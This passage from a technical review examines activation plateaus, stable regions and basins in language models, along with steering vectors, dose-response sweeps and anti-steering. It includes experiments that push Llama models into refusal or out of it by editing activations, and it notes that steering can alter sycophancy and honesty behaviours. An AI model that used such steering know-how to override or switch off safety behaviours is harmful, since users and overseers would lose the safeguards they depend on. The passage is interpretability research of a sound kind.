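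They rotated a real activation in a random direction, keeping its length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately. Flat areas therefore occur around real activations, not throughout activation space.

The experiment was motivated by superposition, the theory that a model stores far more features (concepts it can represent) than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so an active feature produces a faint false reading on many others. These false readings would build up if every layer passed them on, so a network that computes with such features needs some way to suppress faint readings while preserving strong ones. According to the error-correction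 explanation of plateaus, this also suppresses random changes to an activation, because a random change is spread thinly over thousands of features and its effect on each one is small.

The theory also predicts that a change toward another real activation will leave the plateau sooner, because such a change is concentrated in a few hundred features. Heimersheim and Mendel found this, but Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in the result, because the choice of comparison directions may explain much of the difference.

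A reader commented that plateaus don't require superposition, because any model that behaves correctly must give similar outputs for similar inputs, and training doesn't require this consistency far from real activations. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment couldn't test superposition, but replied that the objection didn't explain how the model achieves this consistency. The difference between real and random directions disappeared in a trial that changed the activation at the twelfth layer instead of the second. This suggests the difference arises between those layers rather than when the model converts the final vector into probabilities.

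The conversion can still distort the shape of the curve. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) changed the vector just before that final step, with no layers left to correct the change, and the KL divergence still produced a step-like curve. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its curve starts flat whatever the network does. Plain distance doesn't have this problem, and it shows a plateau in GPT-2 as a gentle, roughly straight slope before the jump. The steepness of that slope varies from case to case.

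### Stable regions in larger models

Janiak and colleagues, whom Heimersheim supervised, extended the method to newer models and coined the term "stable regions". Their curves show how far the output has moved as a fraction of its total movement, so an output that changes at a constant rate gives a straight line with a slope of 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, they compared pairs like these:

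| Prompt A | Ending of prompt B | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| "The house at the end of the street was very" | "in" instead of "very" | Flat, sharp jump, flat |
| "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" | "dust" instead of "mist" | Close to a straight line |

The model's top prediction is "quiet" after "was very" and "a" after "was in". Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activations for these two prompts lie in different stable regions with a boundary between them, while those for "mist" and "dust" probably share a region.

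For three dissimilar pairs, they also plotted the difference in logits between the two prompts' top predictions, and it followed a similar flat-steep-flat curve. Neither mathematical model in the last section can produce this pattern in the log-odds. It is evidence that the layers actually suppress small changes, though it comes from only three hand-picked pairs in one small model. In the persona experiments, log-odds changed linearly with steering strength at moderate strengths, but those experiments steered a middle layer and averaged over many prompts, and either choice could smooth out a jump.

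The larger test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. It covered Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. In both families, the median of the maximum slopes rose with model size. This trend can't come merely from jumps lining up better in larger models.

The curves also became sharper as the models processed more training text. The researchers repeated the test on versions of OLMo that its developers had saved during training and published. With random initial weights, the curves were close to straight. The sharpening leveled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

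The untrained models are a useful control because they have the same architecture and the researchers used the same kind of straight path. A straight path alone bends the curve a little. Between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the direction turns fastest at the midpoint, but at only about 1.3 times its average rate, whereas some of the trained model's curves had slopes above 10.

Curves could become sharper because the model develops more regions or because the existing boundaries narrow. To see which, Janiak and colleagues mapped flat slices of activation space, each passing through three real activations. They colored those three points red, green and blue, and colored every other point by how similar the model's output there is to its outputs at the three. Before training, the colors in OLMo-7B's maps blend smoothly. Later they form solid patches, whose borders narrow as training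 continues. In a few maps, one region also seems to split into two, so both processes may occur.

### What separates one region from another

Janiak and colleagues' data support a more limited claim than their suggestion that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. When they sorted random pairs of passages by maximum slope in Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different ones. (On a logistic curve, a slope of 10 would mean a transition width of about 0.11.) One low-slope pair, a passage ending "The sale of big furniture barely paid the" and another about a character striking up a tune, has little in common except that both passages end in "the".

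This makes sense because, after only one layer, the activation at the last position probably still reflects mainly the token itself, with little of the passage's meaning. But different tokens can share a region, since "mist" and "dust" gave a nearly straight line, as did "breathtaking" and "spectacular". This suggests that tokens share a region when they have similar effects on the next word. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models distinguish more finely between near-synonyms.

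The random pairs also differ from the hand-picked ones in where the path ends. The researchers overwrote only the activation at the last position and kept the rest of prompt A. If the two prompts differ only in their last token, the end of the path reproduces prompt B exactly. With unrelated passages, the path ends with B's last activation in A's context, a combination that text would not normally produce. The trends with size and training therefore describe how models respond to replacing the final activation with one from another passage, rather than to a change of the whole passage.

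A stable region is much larger than the smallest pieces into which a network divides activation space. Each feed-forward step contains thousands of units called gates, which let signals through to varying degrees. In networks with the simplest kind of gate, every combination of open and closed gates corresponds to a small cell, or polytope, inside which the network is exactly linear. Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had opposite signs at the two ends of a path. There were usually hundreds or thousands, although the path typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions, so a boundary is not the result of one gate switching. The true number of flips is higher, because the count misses gates that flipped and flipped back, as well as every gate in the other layers.

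Most boundaries lie near the middle of the path. Giglemiani and colleagues interpolated between 1,000 pairs of real activations, A and B, in GPT-2 small. The steepest change came 52% of the way from A to B on average, and usually between 30% and 70%. They suggest that the later layers process a blend with less than 30% of B as a noisy version of A, and one with more than 70% as a noisy version of B. When B was a random point instead of a real activation, the steepest change came later, at 65% on average.

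### How layers build a plateau

The jump becomes sharper when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. When Janiak and colleagues overwrote the activation after layer 7 of the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother than when they overwrote it after layer 1, but still jumped near the middle.

Follow-up experiments in 2025 measured the curve after each of the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the ends of the curve a little more and steepened the middle, so no single layer created the plateau. The effect also appeared when the interpolation started late in the network, although early layers contributed more than later ones.

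Many mild effects can add up to an abrupt one. For example, suppose every layer moves a point at position u between A (u = 0) and B (u = 1) to 3u² − 2u³. This pulls points toward the nearer end and leaves the midpoint where it is. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three.

| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the midpoint | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.6 | 58 |
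| Stretch of path from 10% to 90% | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.018 |

One such layer produces a curve most people would call gradual, while ten produce something close to a sudden jump. Real layers differ and don't follow this formula, but the example shows why the number of remaining layers matters so much.

The GPT-2 Large experiments also tested the two parts of a layer separately. Replacing the output of every feed-forward step with its average along the path eliminated the plateaus. Doing the same to the attention steps changed the curves only slightly, although attention contains a softmax, which can also produce plateaus. Finlayson and colleagues, who describe stable regions as attracting basins, also attribute the correction mainly to feed-forward layers. Normalization seems unnecessary for the plateaus, because a version of GPT-2 Large modified to work without it gave almost the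 same curves. At the boundary, the feed-forward steps were unusually sensitive to small changes in their input, and more of their gates flipped per unit of distance than elsewhere.

Janiak and colleagues report similar plateaus in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, Google's open-weight family. They don't explain the exception, and it may depend on the method. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, their main model. They rotated activations instead of following straight lines, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer because the last one tends to behave atypically. Janiak and colleagues measured after the last layer.

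### Testing the error-correction explanation

A plateau alone is weak evidence for error correction, since a model could be insensitive to small changes of every kind. Under the superposition theory, the network should respond readily to a change along one feature but suppress a change of the same size spread over several features, because interference looks like a spread-out change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by comparing pure directions with mixtures of two.

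Their candidate features were 33 directions, each made by subtracting one average activation from another, as many steering vectors are. For gender, they used sentences such as "He ran home" and matching ones such as "She ran home". Fourteen directions represent concepts such as gender, ten represent natural languages and nine programming languages. They rotated the activation at an early layer toward one direction, toward another, or toward a mixture of both, and recorded the angle at which the plateau ended. They defined this as the angle at which the output had moved by half the smaller of the two maximum responses along the pure directions. Each curve was the median over 30 snippets of web text.

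They then fitted the formula

response = F(w₁·|x|^p + w₂·|y|^p)

Here x and y are the sizes of the change along the two directions, w₁ and w₂ measure how sensitive the model is to each, and F can be any function of the sum. The plateau ends when the sum reaches a fixed value. If the axes are rescaled so that either direction alone ends the plateau at a distance of 1, the edge of the plateau is the curve

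|x|^p + |y|^p = 1

This holds constant the Lp norm, a generalized measure of length. When p = 2, the norm is ordinary length and the plateau's edge is a circle, so the plateau ends at the same distance for a mixture as for a pure direction. As p increases, the edge bulges toward a square. In the limit of infinite p, the plateau ends only when x or y reaches its own threshold.

In an even mixture, x = y, so each equals 2^(−1/p) and the whole change has length 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This length is 1 for p = 2, about 1.12 for p = 3 and about 1.41 for the square.

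The dividing line is p = 2 because error correction can't favor features over mixtures at that value. If the model is equally sensitive to both features, the effect depends only on x² + y², so a mixture has as much effect as a feature. If it is more sensitive to one, the effect of a mixture lies between those of the two features, so interference has more effect than the weaker feature. The same problem arises with any number of features. At p = 2, the response has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the activation has dimensions, but superposition involves far more features than dimensions. A value above 2 removes this limit.

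The table gives the average p for each kind of direction in Gemma-2-9B and the extra length an even mixture would need according to the formula.

| Kind of direction | Average p | Extra length for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between matched sets of prompts | 2.42 | 6% |
| Parts found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into a few components | 2.28 | 4% |
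| Directions optimized to have a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 3% |
| Difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 1% |
| Directions in which ordinary activations vary most | 2.03 | 0.5% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The comparison with randomly paired prompts is the most informative, because those directions come from the same kind of subtraction as the matched ones but don't represent a shared concept. Their p is close to 2. The result for matched prompts also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and with different layers, thresholds and measures of the output. Gradually rotating the matched directions toward random ones lowered p steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The evidence for the optimized directions is weaker, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.01 to 2.42.

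The selectivity therefore appears real but slight. A mixture needs only a few percent more length than a pure direction, which is far from a separate threshold for each feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network whose features they knew exactly, p was 3–3.4. It fell to 2.3–2.6 when they used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. This makes a higher value plausible for language models, but the toy network can't establish the size of the effect because it has two layers and an unusual activation function.

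A value of p above 2 also doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary trials, a search for the directions with the highest p found many that didn't otherwise behave like features. The paper acknowledges other possible explanations for the plateaus, including a general robustness acquired in training. Another possibility is that real activations lie near a thin surface and the layers move stray points back toward it, which would correct errors without using fixed feature directions.

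### From blended activations to real behavior

A blend of two activations may not behave like a real activation, even though it resembles one in many respects. Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations for GPT-2 from the components that a sparse autoencoder finds in real ones. Their best version matched how often the main component occurs in text and the angles between the components. Paths toward these synthetic activations jumped at nearly the same place as paths toward real ones, but paths starting from them had a weaker plateau than paths starting from real ones, about the same as for a random starting point.

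Real activations therefore have some property that these imitations lack, and blends may lack it too. None of these experiments measured how often ordinary text puts an activation close to a boundary. If this is common, small changes in wording could also move an activation across a boundary. Otherwise, the boundaries matter mainly to people who edit activations directly.

The experiments also used passages of only five or ten tokens and changed one position, usually the last. Most of them recorded the distance between vectors or the prediction of a single next token. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim generated some longer text and found that steering toward poverty and femininity together could produce a story about a homeless woman. Their 14 concept directions include refusal and honesty, but the plateau test measured only how far a late activation moved, not whether the model refused a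 request or told the truth.

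## Basins in activation space and steering as a move between them

Engineers usually choose a steering strength by trial and error. Finlayson and colleagues argue that activations from real text lie in separate basins, which are regions that later layers compress relative to their surroundings. In their account, steering works by moving an activation across a boundary into another basin. They tested this on refusals and on switching a model from English to Chinese, so their results are more direct evidence about behavior than the plateau experiments are.

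### Probing along a circle

Finlayson and colleagues had trouble with straight paths because of normalization. Far out along a straight line, the direction of the activation hardly changes, so a layer that normalizes its input adds nearly the same vector c at every point, and its effect approaches f(x) = x + c. This shift leaves the distances between neighboring points unchanged, so the experiment shows neither compression nor expansion.

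On a circle around the origin, all points have the same length and the direction keeps changing. Let x be an activation, x̂ the vector of length 1 in the same direction, and u a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The circle is

γ(θ) = ‖x‖·(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. An angle of 0° gives x itself, and 180° gives its opposite, −x. The researchers ran the points on the circle through a block of one or more layers, which produced a closed curve η(θ). They then computed the speed of this curve, ‖dη/dθ‖, which is the distance the output moves per unit of rotation.

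Speed is low where the layers have squeezed neighboring points together and high where they have spread them apart. It is the slope of the kind of curve plotted in the plateau experiments. In the last section's example, where each layer moves a point at position u to 3u² − 2u³, the speed after one layer is 6u(1 − u), which is zero at both ends and peaks at 1.5 in the middle.

A basin is a stretch of the circle where the speed is lower than on either side. The definition uses relative speed because activation vectors tend to grow longer as they pass through a model, which can raise the speed all around the circle.

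### The barrier between two activations

When u is a random direction, the speed is low around a real activation and peaks at about 90° on either side. The speed can dip similarly around artificial activations. Real and artificial activations give different results when the circle passes through the directions of two activations and its points go through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Between two real activations, the speed rises to a peak, which the paper calls a velocity barrier. Two artificial activations usually share one basin, with no barrier between them.

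The artificial activations were either "Gaussian", meaning random draws with the same mean and covariance as real activations, or "shuffled", meaning each coordinate came from a different real activation. Shuffling preserves the typical values of each coordinate but destroys the relationships between them.

To test how reliable the difference is, the researchers drew 128 new pairs of real activations and measured the height of the barrier between each pair's two low points, counting it as zero if the pair shared a basin. They summarised the results as an AUROC, the probability that a random real pair has a higher barrier than a random artificial pair, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

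| Model | Real pairs against Gaussian pairs | Real pairs against shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

The barriers therefore depend on something in real activations that their mean and covariance don't capture. The pairs came from random positions in random documents, and most of them probably involved different tokens. So the barriers may partly separate tokens, as the boundaries in the plateau experiments did, and they don't show that each basin corresponds to a meaning. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts.

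The paper also reports that real activations generally get a little longer at each layer, while artificial ones get shorter at many layers. An activation can get shorter only if the layer adds a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. As artificial activations pass through more layers, their growth rate approaches that of real activations. The paper presents this as a sign that the layers move them toward more natural regions. This evidence is only suggestive, because two activations can grow at the same rate and still be far apart.

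### Two basins for refusal

To study refusal, the researchers used Llama 3 8B Instruct and the steering vector described in the first section, which is the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests. They mapped the compression around the activation at each token of a response, with the refusal direction on one axis and a random direction on the other.

When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", the activations lay in one basin, and many of the maps showed a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?", the activations lay in a deep basin on the refusal side, often with a shallow one on the compliance side. The researchers then asked about the sky again and moved the activation at the first token position of the response to the point of lowest speed on the refusal side. The model refused, and the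 activations at later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin without being steered. Refusal steering normally uses a weaker push at every position in the request and the response.

The paper illustrates this with two requests and gives no success rate. There is also a simpler explanation for why steering one position was enough. According to *CircuitSteer* (2026), a model typically commits to refusing at the first token it generates. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) relies on the same idea and, during generation, steers only the first token of the reply. If steering makes a reply open with "I can't", the rest of the refusal can follow from those words. The later activations may lie in the refusal basin only because the model is continuing a refusal.

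One could test this by inserting the same opening words without steering and mapping the later activations, and by steering many requests to points just before and after the boundary. If basins control refusal, the probability of refusal should jump at the boundary instead of rising steadily with distance.

### Choosing the strength for each token

The quantitative test uses languages with different scripts, so that a single token usually identifies the language. For each language, Finlayson and colleagues averaged layer-16 activations from Wikipedia articles. Subtracting the English average from the Chinese average gives a vector that steers toward Chinese. Maps along this direction and the corresponding one for Greek show three basins, one per language, the largest for English. Along the path toward Chinese, greedy decoding produced English tokens from points in the first basin and Chinese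 tokens from points in the second.

If steering works by moving activations between basins, a fixed strength will fail whenever it moves an activation too little to reach the target basin or so far that it goes past it. Suppose that three activations land in the Chinese basin at strengths of 0.6 to 1.0, 0.9 to 1.4 and 1.3 to 1.9. A strength of 0.95 works for the first two and 1.35 for the last two, but no single strength works for all three.

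The adaptive method measures the speed along the steering direction for each activation and chooses the strength, up to a set maximum, that moves the activation to the deepest low point ahead. If the only other low point is in the opposite direction, the output is often already in Chinese, and the method applies no steering. If there is no other low point, which happened for fewer than 0.5% of tokens, the method uses a fixed strength.

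The researchers compared this with three alternatives. The untuned version adds the plain difference between the averages. The tuned version uses one strength for every token, chosen on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia to minimise non-Chinese output. The oracle picks the best strength for each test token after seeing the results, so no choice of strength can do better. It still fails on some tokens, mainly in the middle of English words, where no strength produces Chinese.

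They tested Llama 3.1 on 10,000 held-out tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb, a web text dataset. Each cell of the table gives the Wikipedia figure first and the web text figure second. The web text is out of distribution because the tuning used only Wikipedia. The rest of the output is tokens that belong to no particular language, such as punctuation.

| Strength | Greedy token is Chinese | Greedy token is non-Chinese | Probability of Chinese tokens | Probability of non-Chinese tokens |
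|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% / 58.6% | 17.2% / 18.7% | 61.6% / 63.8% | 20.1% / 21.5% |
| Tuned | 68.1% / 74.8% | 11.2% / 8.2% | 69.5% / 77.6% | 13.8% / 10.4% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% / 77.9% | 10.6% / 6.6% | 70.7% / 79.5% | 12.8% / 9.2% |
| Oracle | 79.1% / 82.4% | 4.4% / 3.9% | 73.2% / 80.3% | 9.4% / 7.7% |

The adaptive method did better than the tuned strength on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. The paper's headline figures are a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens and a 4% increase in Chinese ones. These are relative changes on web text, equal to 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. On Wikipedia the gains were only 0.6 and 1.0 points. Tuning the strength alone had already achieved most of the improvement over the untuned vector. Measured by non-Chinese greedy tokens, the adaptive method closed 37% of the remaining gap to the oracle on web text and 9%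 on Wikipedia.

The larger gain on web text makes sense, because a strength tuned on one kind of text may not suit another, while the adaptive method measures each activation afresh. The adaptive method also needs no labeled examples for tuning, but it runs many points through several layers for each token, which requires extra computation.

The experiment shows that low points in speed are useful for choosing a steering strength, but not that basins are the reason, because other ways of adjusting the strength for each token might work as well. For example, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* compares an activation with the average accepted and average refused activations, and moves it by its distance to the nearer of the two. A similar rule based on the language averages would be a good comparison. Another would be to use the tuned strength but leave some tokens unsteered, as the adaptive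 method does, since this may account for part of the gain. The test also checks only the script of one token, so a meaningless Chinese character counts as a success.

### A study that found flips but no attraction

Jimenez's forum post *There are walls in Language Models* reached a different conclusion about whether such regions attract activations. Jimenez recorded activations at layer 40 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B for 207 prompts and grouped them into five clusters. For each of five pairs of prompts, Jimenez then gave the model one prompt, replaced its layer-40 activation with a blend of the two prompts' activations, and generated 30 tokens. This was repeated for 11 blends per pair.

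Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model named Paris and went on to list other capitals. Blending toward a prompt about a cat in a living room did not change this output up to the halfway point. At 60% the model switched to incomplete sentences about French landmarks, and the text then stayed the same to the end of the path. Blending from a prompt for a story about a lighthouse keeper toward the France prompt produced four different openings along the path, including one in which the keeper is called Paris.

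These flips are weaker evidence of boundaries than they appear. The text was identical at many neighboring steps, which suggests greedy decoding. Because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, the text can change abruptly even if the underlying probabilities changed smoothly, as they may have here. The output also changed abruptly, from European capitals to the Nile, for one of the two control pairs, whose prompts belong to the same cluster.

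The study also uses a "detour ratio" as evidence for walls between clusters. It linked each activation to its eight nearest neighbors, then divided the length of the shortest route between two activations through these links by the straight-line distance. The ratio was exactly 1 for the two controls and 2.7 to 3 for pairs in different clusters. But any two activations with a direct link have a ratio of exactly 1. And in a space with 5,376 dimensions, scattered points tend to be about equally far apart, so a route with three links may be nearly three times as long as the straight line even without a wall.

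To test for attraction, Jimenez inserted activations from the flip points and tracked the layer-40 activation over the next 40 generated tokens. The distances to the cluster centers stayed level or increased, and Jimenez concluded that the clusters determine where a response starts but don't pull activations toward them. However, activations that started at the center of a cluster behaved the same way. The centers came from activations recorded on prompts, so they may be poor reference points for tokens in the middle of a reply. If so, the test couldn't have detected attraction.

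The work by Finlayson and colleagues also deserves more weight than the forum post. The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, tested the barriers on three models against artificial controls, and their steering test covers 20,000 tokens. The forum post describes itself as exploratory and reports an injection experiment with five pairs on one model. LessWrong automatically rejected the post for containing AI-written or AI-edited text, but keeps it on public view. The forum's policy forbids such text for first-time writers. The automatic rejection isn't a judgment on the experiments, and the post links to its notebooks and reports its negative result openly. But the result is weak evidence against attraction because the sample is small and the controls are uninformative.

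### What would count as attraction

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "attractor". In mathematics, an attractor draws nearby states closer as a process continues. Low relative speed is a weaker property. If the layers move points apart by a factor of 3 near the boundary and 1.2 inside the basin, the basin is compressed relative to its surroundings, but the points inside it have still moved apart. The studies also followed different processes. Finlayson and colleagues looked at successive layers within one run of the model, while Jimenez looked at successive tokens, each of which starts a new run.

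There is some evidence that later layers correct a disturbance to the residual stream. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected steering vectors into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared the residual stream with that of an undisturbed run. The angle between the two shrank over later layers, and the part of the difference along the injected vector decayed exponentially. The decay is better evidence of correction than the shrinking angle, which could occur simply because later layers add the same long vectors to both runs. The residual stream carries an addition forward unchanged unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. The disturbance still had lasting effects. When the researchers injected the vector into one of ten sentences at an early layer, the model could identify which one with up to 88% accuracy, because attention had carried information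 about it to later tokens.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, likewise found that adjacent layers cancel some parts of each other's output and reinforce others. They suggest that this helps explain why steering needs such large strengths. Neither result shows that separate basins exist, since a model could correct disturbances in the same way everywhere in activation space.

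In an earlier test, *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) moved the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to points on a two-dimensional grid. The stream returned fairly close to its usual path after moves at middle layers, but often ended up far away after moves at the first or second-to-last layer. The test used one prompt and followed only two dimensions. Also, when the stream returns to the same path from many starting points, that looks more like a single large basin than a cluster of small ones.

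The evidence for attraction across generated tokens is weaker. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled correct and false answers to the same prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B and swapped activations between them. Inserting an activation from a false answer spoiled a correct one in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer, while the reverse swap repaired a false answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that false answers form an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave. But each percentage comes from only 24 trials, and the controls covered only the repairs, so the study can't rule out that almost any disturbance would spoil a correct answer. The small number of trials also makes the repair rate imprecise. At the same layer and token position, it was 29.2% in one part of the study and 12.5% in another.

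The main difficulty is separating the effect of the model's internal state from the effect of the text it has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) did this for a related behavior in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered models toward irrelevant topics and found that in 3.8% of responses, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Four smaller models did so in fewer than 1% of responses. To see how much of the recovery came from the text, they gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length. This opening accounted for roughly half of the improvement in quality after a correction.

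A decisive test of whether basins attract activations across layers would start from many points on both sides of a velocity barrier and record each point's distance from the undisturbed activation after every layer. Dividing this distance by the typical distance between unrelated activations at the same layer would correct for the growth of activations across layers. If the basins attract, the ratio should keep falling for points on the same side of the barrier as the undisturbed activation, while points on the far side approach the other activation. If the regions are only starting points and do not attract, the ratio should stay roughly constant on both sides.

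The test for generated text would be to steer the model at one token, switch the steering off, and then force the steered and unsteered runs to continue with identical words. Any difference that remained in the later activations would have to come from the model's internal state. If no difference remained, the words of the refusal would explain the apparent pull of the refusal basin.

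## Sweeps of steering strength and steering that reverses direction

The language-switching test in the last section used a separate steering strength for every token. A simpler method is a sweep, in which the researcher adds one fixed steering vector at a series of strengths and records the behavior at each. The results are often called dose-response curves because drug trials vary the dose in the same way. A sweep shows where a behavior changes and how fast. It can also show the behavior moving opposite to the intended direction, which researchers call anti-steering.

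### A vector that works on average

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran sweeps on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 sets of questions about behaviors such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question had two possible answers, one of which fit the behavior. For each set, they made a steering vector in the usual way, from the difference between average activations.

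They tested seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the log-odds between the two answers (the logit of the fitting answer minus the logit of the other). They measured how well steering worked by the slope of a straight line fitted to these results. The slope is a poor measure of abruptness, because a steady rise and a sudden jump can have the same slope.

For every behavior, the slope varied widely between questions and was negative for some. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. (*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* cites this study for a rate of 30–50% of inputs, but the study gives no such general range.) An average can hide these reversals. If 60 questions have a slope of 2 and 40 have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, and the vector appears to work.

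Part of the variation came from the answer format. In one set, the model was easier to steer when the answer matching the intended behavior was labeled "B", and in another when it was labeled "A", even though the researchers had assigned the labels at random. In some sets, such biases explained much of the variation between questions. The vector had apparently picked up something other than the intended behavior.

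Bigelow and colleagues' formula assumes that steering with strength s adds the same amount, a·s, to the log-odds for every prompt. In these results, a differs between prompts and can have either sign, even where the average follows a straight line. Choosing a different strength for each prompt, as Finlayson and colleagues' adaptive method does, corrects steering that is too weak or too strong, but it can't help a prompt for which every positive strength makes things worse.

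### What predicts anti-steering

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested the same Llama model on 36 sets of questions, comparing steering at strength 1 with no steering. Steering lowered the log-odds of the answer it was meant to promote on about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. These figures count any decrease, however small, so the model's preferred answer may well stay the same.

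Two properties of the training data predicted where steering would be reliable. Each training question gives a difference between two activations, and steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations for fitting and non-fitting answers formed separate groups along the steering vector. Both results make sense because an average of vectors that point in very different directions may represent few of them well.

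Training prompts rewritten in seven formats produced steering vectors that often pointed in quite different directions, but none was clearly more reliable. Braun (2026) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis from the same project, that a steering vector is a straight-line approximation, which works badly for behaviors that the model represents nonlinearly.

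### The curvature of behavior

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* attributes the problem to a small, highly sensitive part of the steering vector. The researchers chose a target token for each behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss L(v) as the average of −log p(target token) over a set of prompts when the model is steered with vector v. The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to v. For a unit vector u, uᵀHu is the curvature along u, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as v moves in that direction.

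The main term of the Hessian is

H ≈ s² · average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where p lists the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. J, the Jacobian, records how much each logit changes when each coordinate of the steered activation changes. Ju is therefore the list of logit changes that a small step along u produces. Multiplying out the formula gives

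uᵀHu ≈ s² · average variance of the logit changes in Ju

with each token weighted by its probability. Suppose that "Great" and "Terrible" each have a probability of 50%. A step that raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1 has a variance of 1. A step that raises both by 1 has a variance of 0, and it leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, the variance of M plays the same role in the cost of weak steering.

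The full Hessian has a second term, which comes from the nonlinearity of the later layers. The paper argues that the main term usually dominates.

Directions with high curvature are called sharp and those with low curvature flat. The models' activations have 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates, so the full matrix H would have 13 to 17 million entries. The researchers instead used the Lanczos method, which needs only the product of H with one vector at a time. They estimated each product Hu by moving v slightly forward and backward along u and comparing the gradients of the loss at the two points. Forty rounds on 12 prompts took about 40 seconds per layer and approximated the sharpest and flattest directions.

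They then split each steering vector into its component along the 15 sharpest directions and the remainder. The sharp component made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Removing 5% leaves a vector 97.5% as long that points about 13° away from the original. But 15 random directions would account for only about 0.4% on average, so the steering vectors align with the sharp directions more than they would by chance.

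### Results in 36 conditions

The study covered three models, three layers in each, and four behaviors: positive sentiment, honest disagreement with misconceptions, respectful replies to provocation, and refusal of harmful requests. For each of the 36 combinations, the researchers tested ten steering strengths from 0.25 to 5 on 100 prompts. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The reversal rate is the share of prompts for which the target token was less likely than an opposing token, averaged over the ten strengths. For this test, the researchers scaled the sharp component up to the length of the full vector.

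| Model | Condition numbers | Reversal rates along sharp directions | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 to 673 | 53% to 100% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 to 3,727 | 76% to 100% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 75 to 1,242 | 60% to 89% | 76% |

The condition numbers show that sensitivity differs greatly between directions, but they are rough estimates. In one check, increasing the Lanczos rounds from 20 to 80 raised the estimate from 766 to 1,488, because the extra rounds found flatter directions.

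The reversal rates for sharp directions are less striking when compared with those for random directions, which were 60% to 86% in most conditions. Of the 36 rates for sharp directions, 19 were no higher than 86%. Flat directions had lower reversal rates than random ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and behavior, and reached 0% for sentiment in Qwen. But even at the best layer, their rates were 50% or more in half of the combinations.

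This is probably partly because a reversal is defined by which token is more probable, not by whether steering moved the probabilities the wrong way. If the opposing token was already more probable without steering, a vector that narrows the gap without closing it still counts as a reversal. Stretching also made the vector's component along the sharp directions about 4.5 to 10 times as large as in the original.

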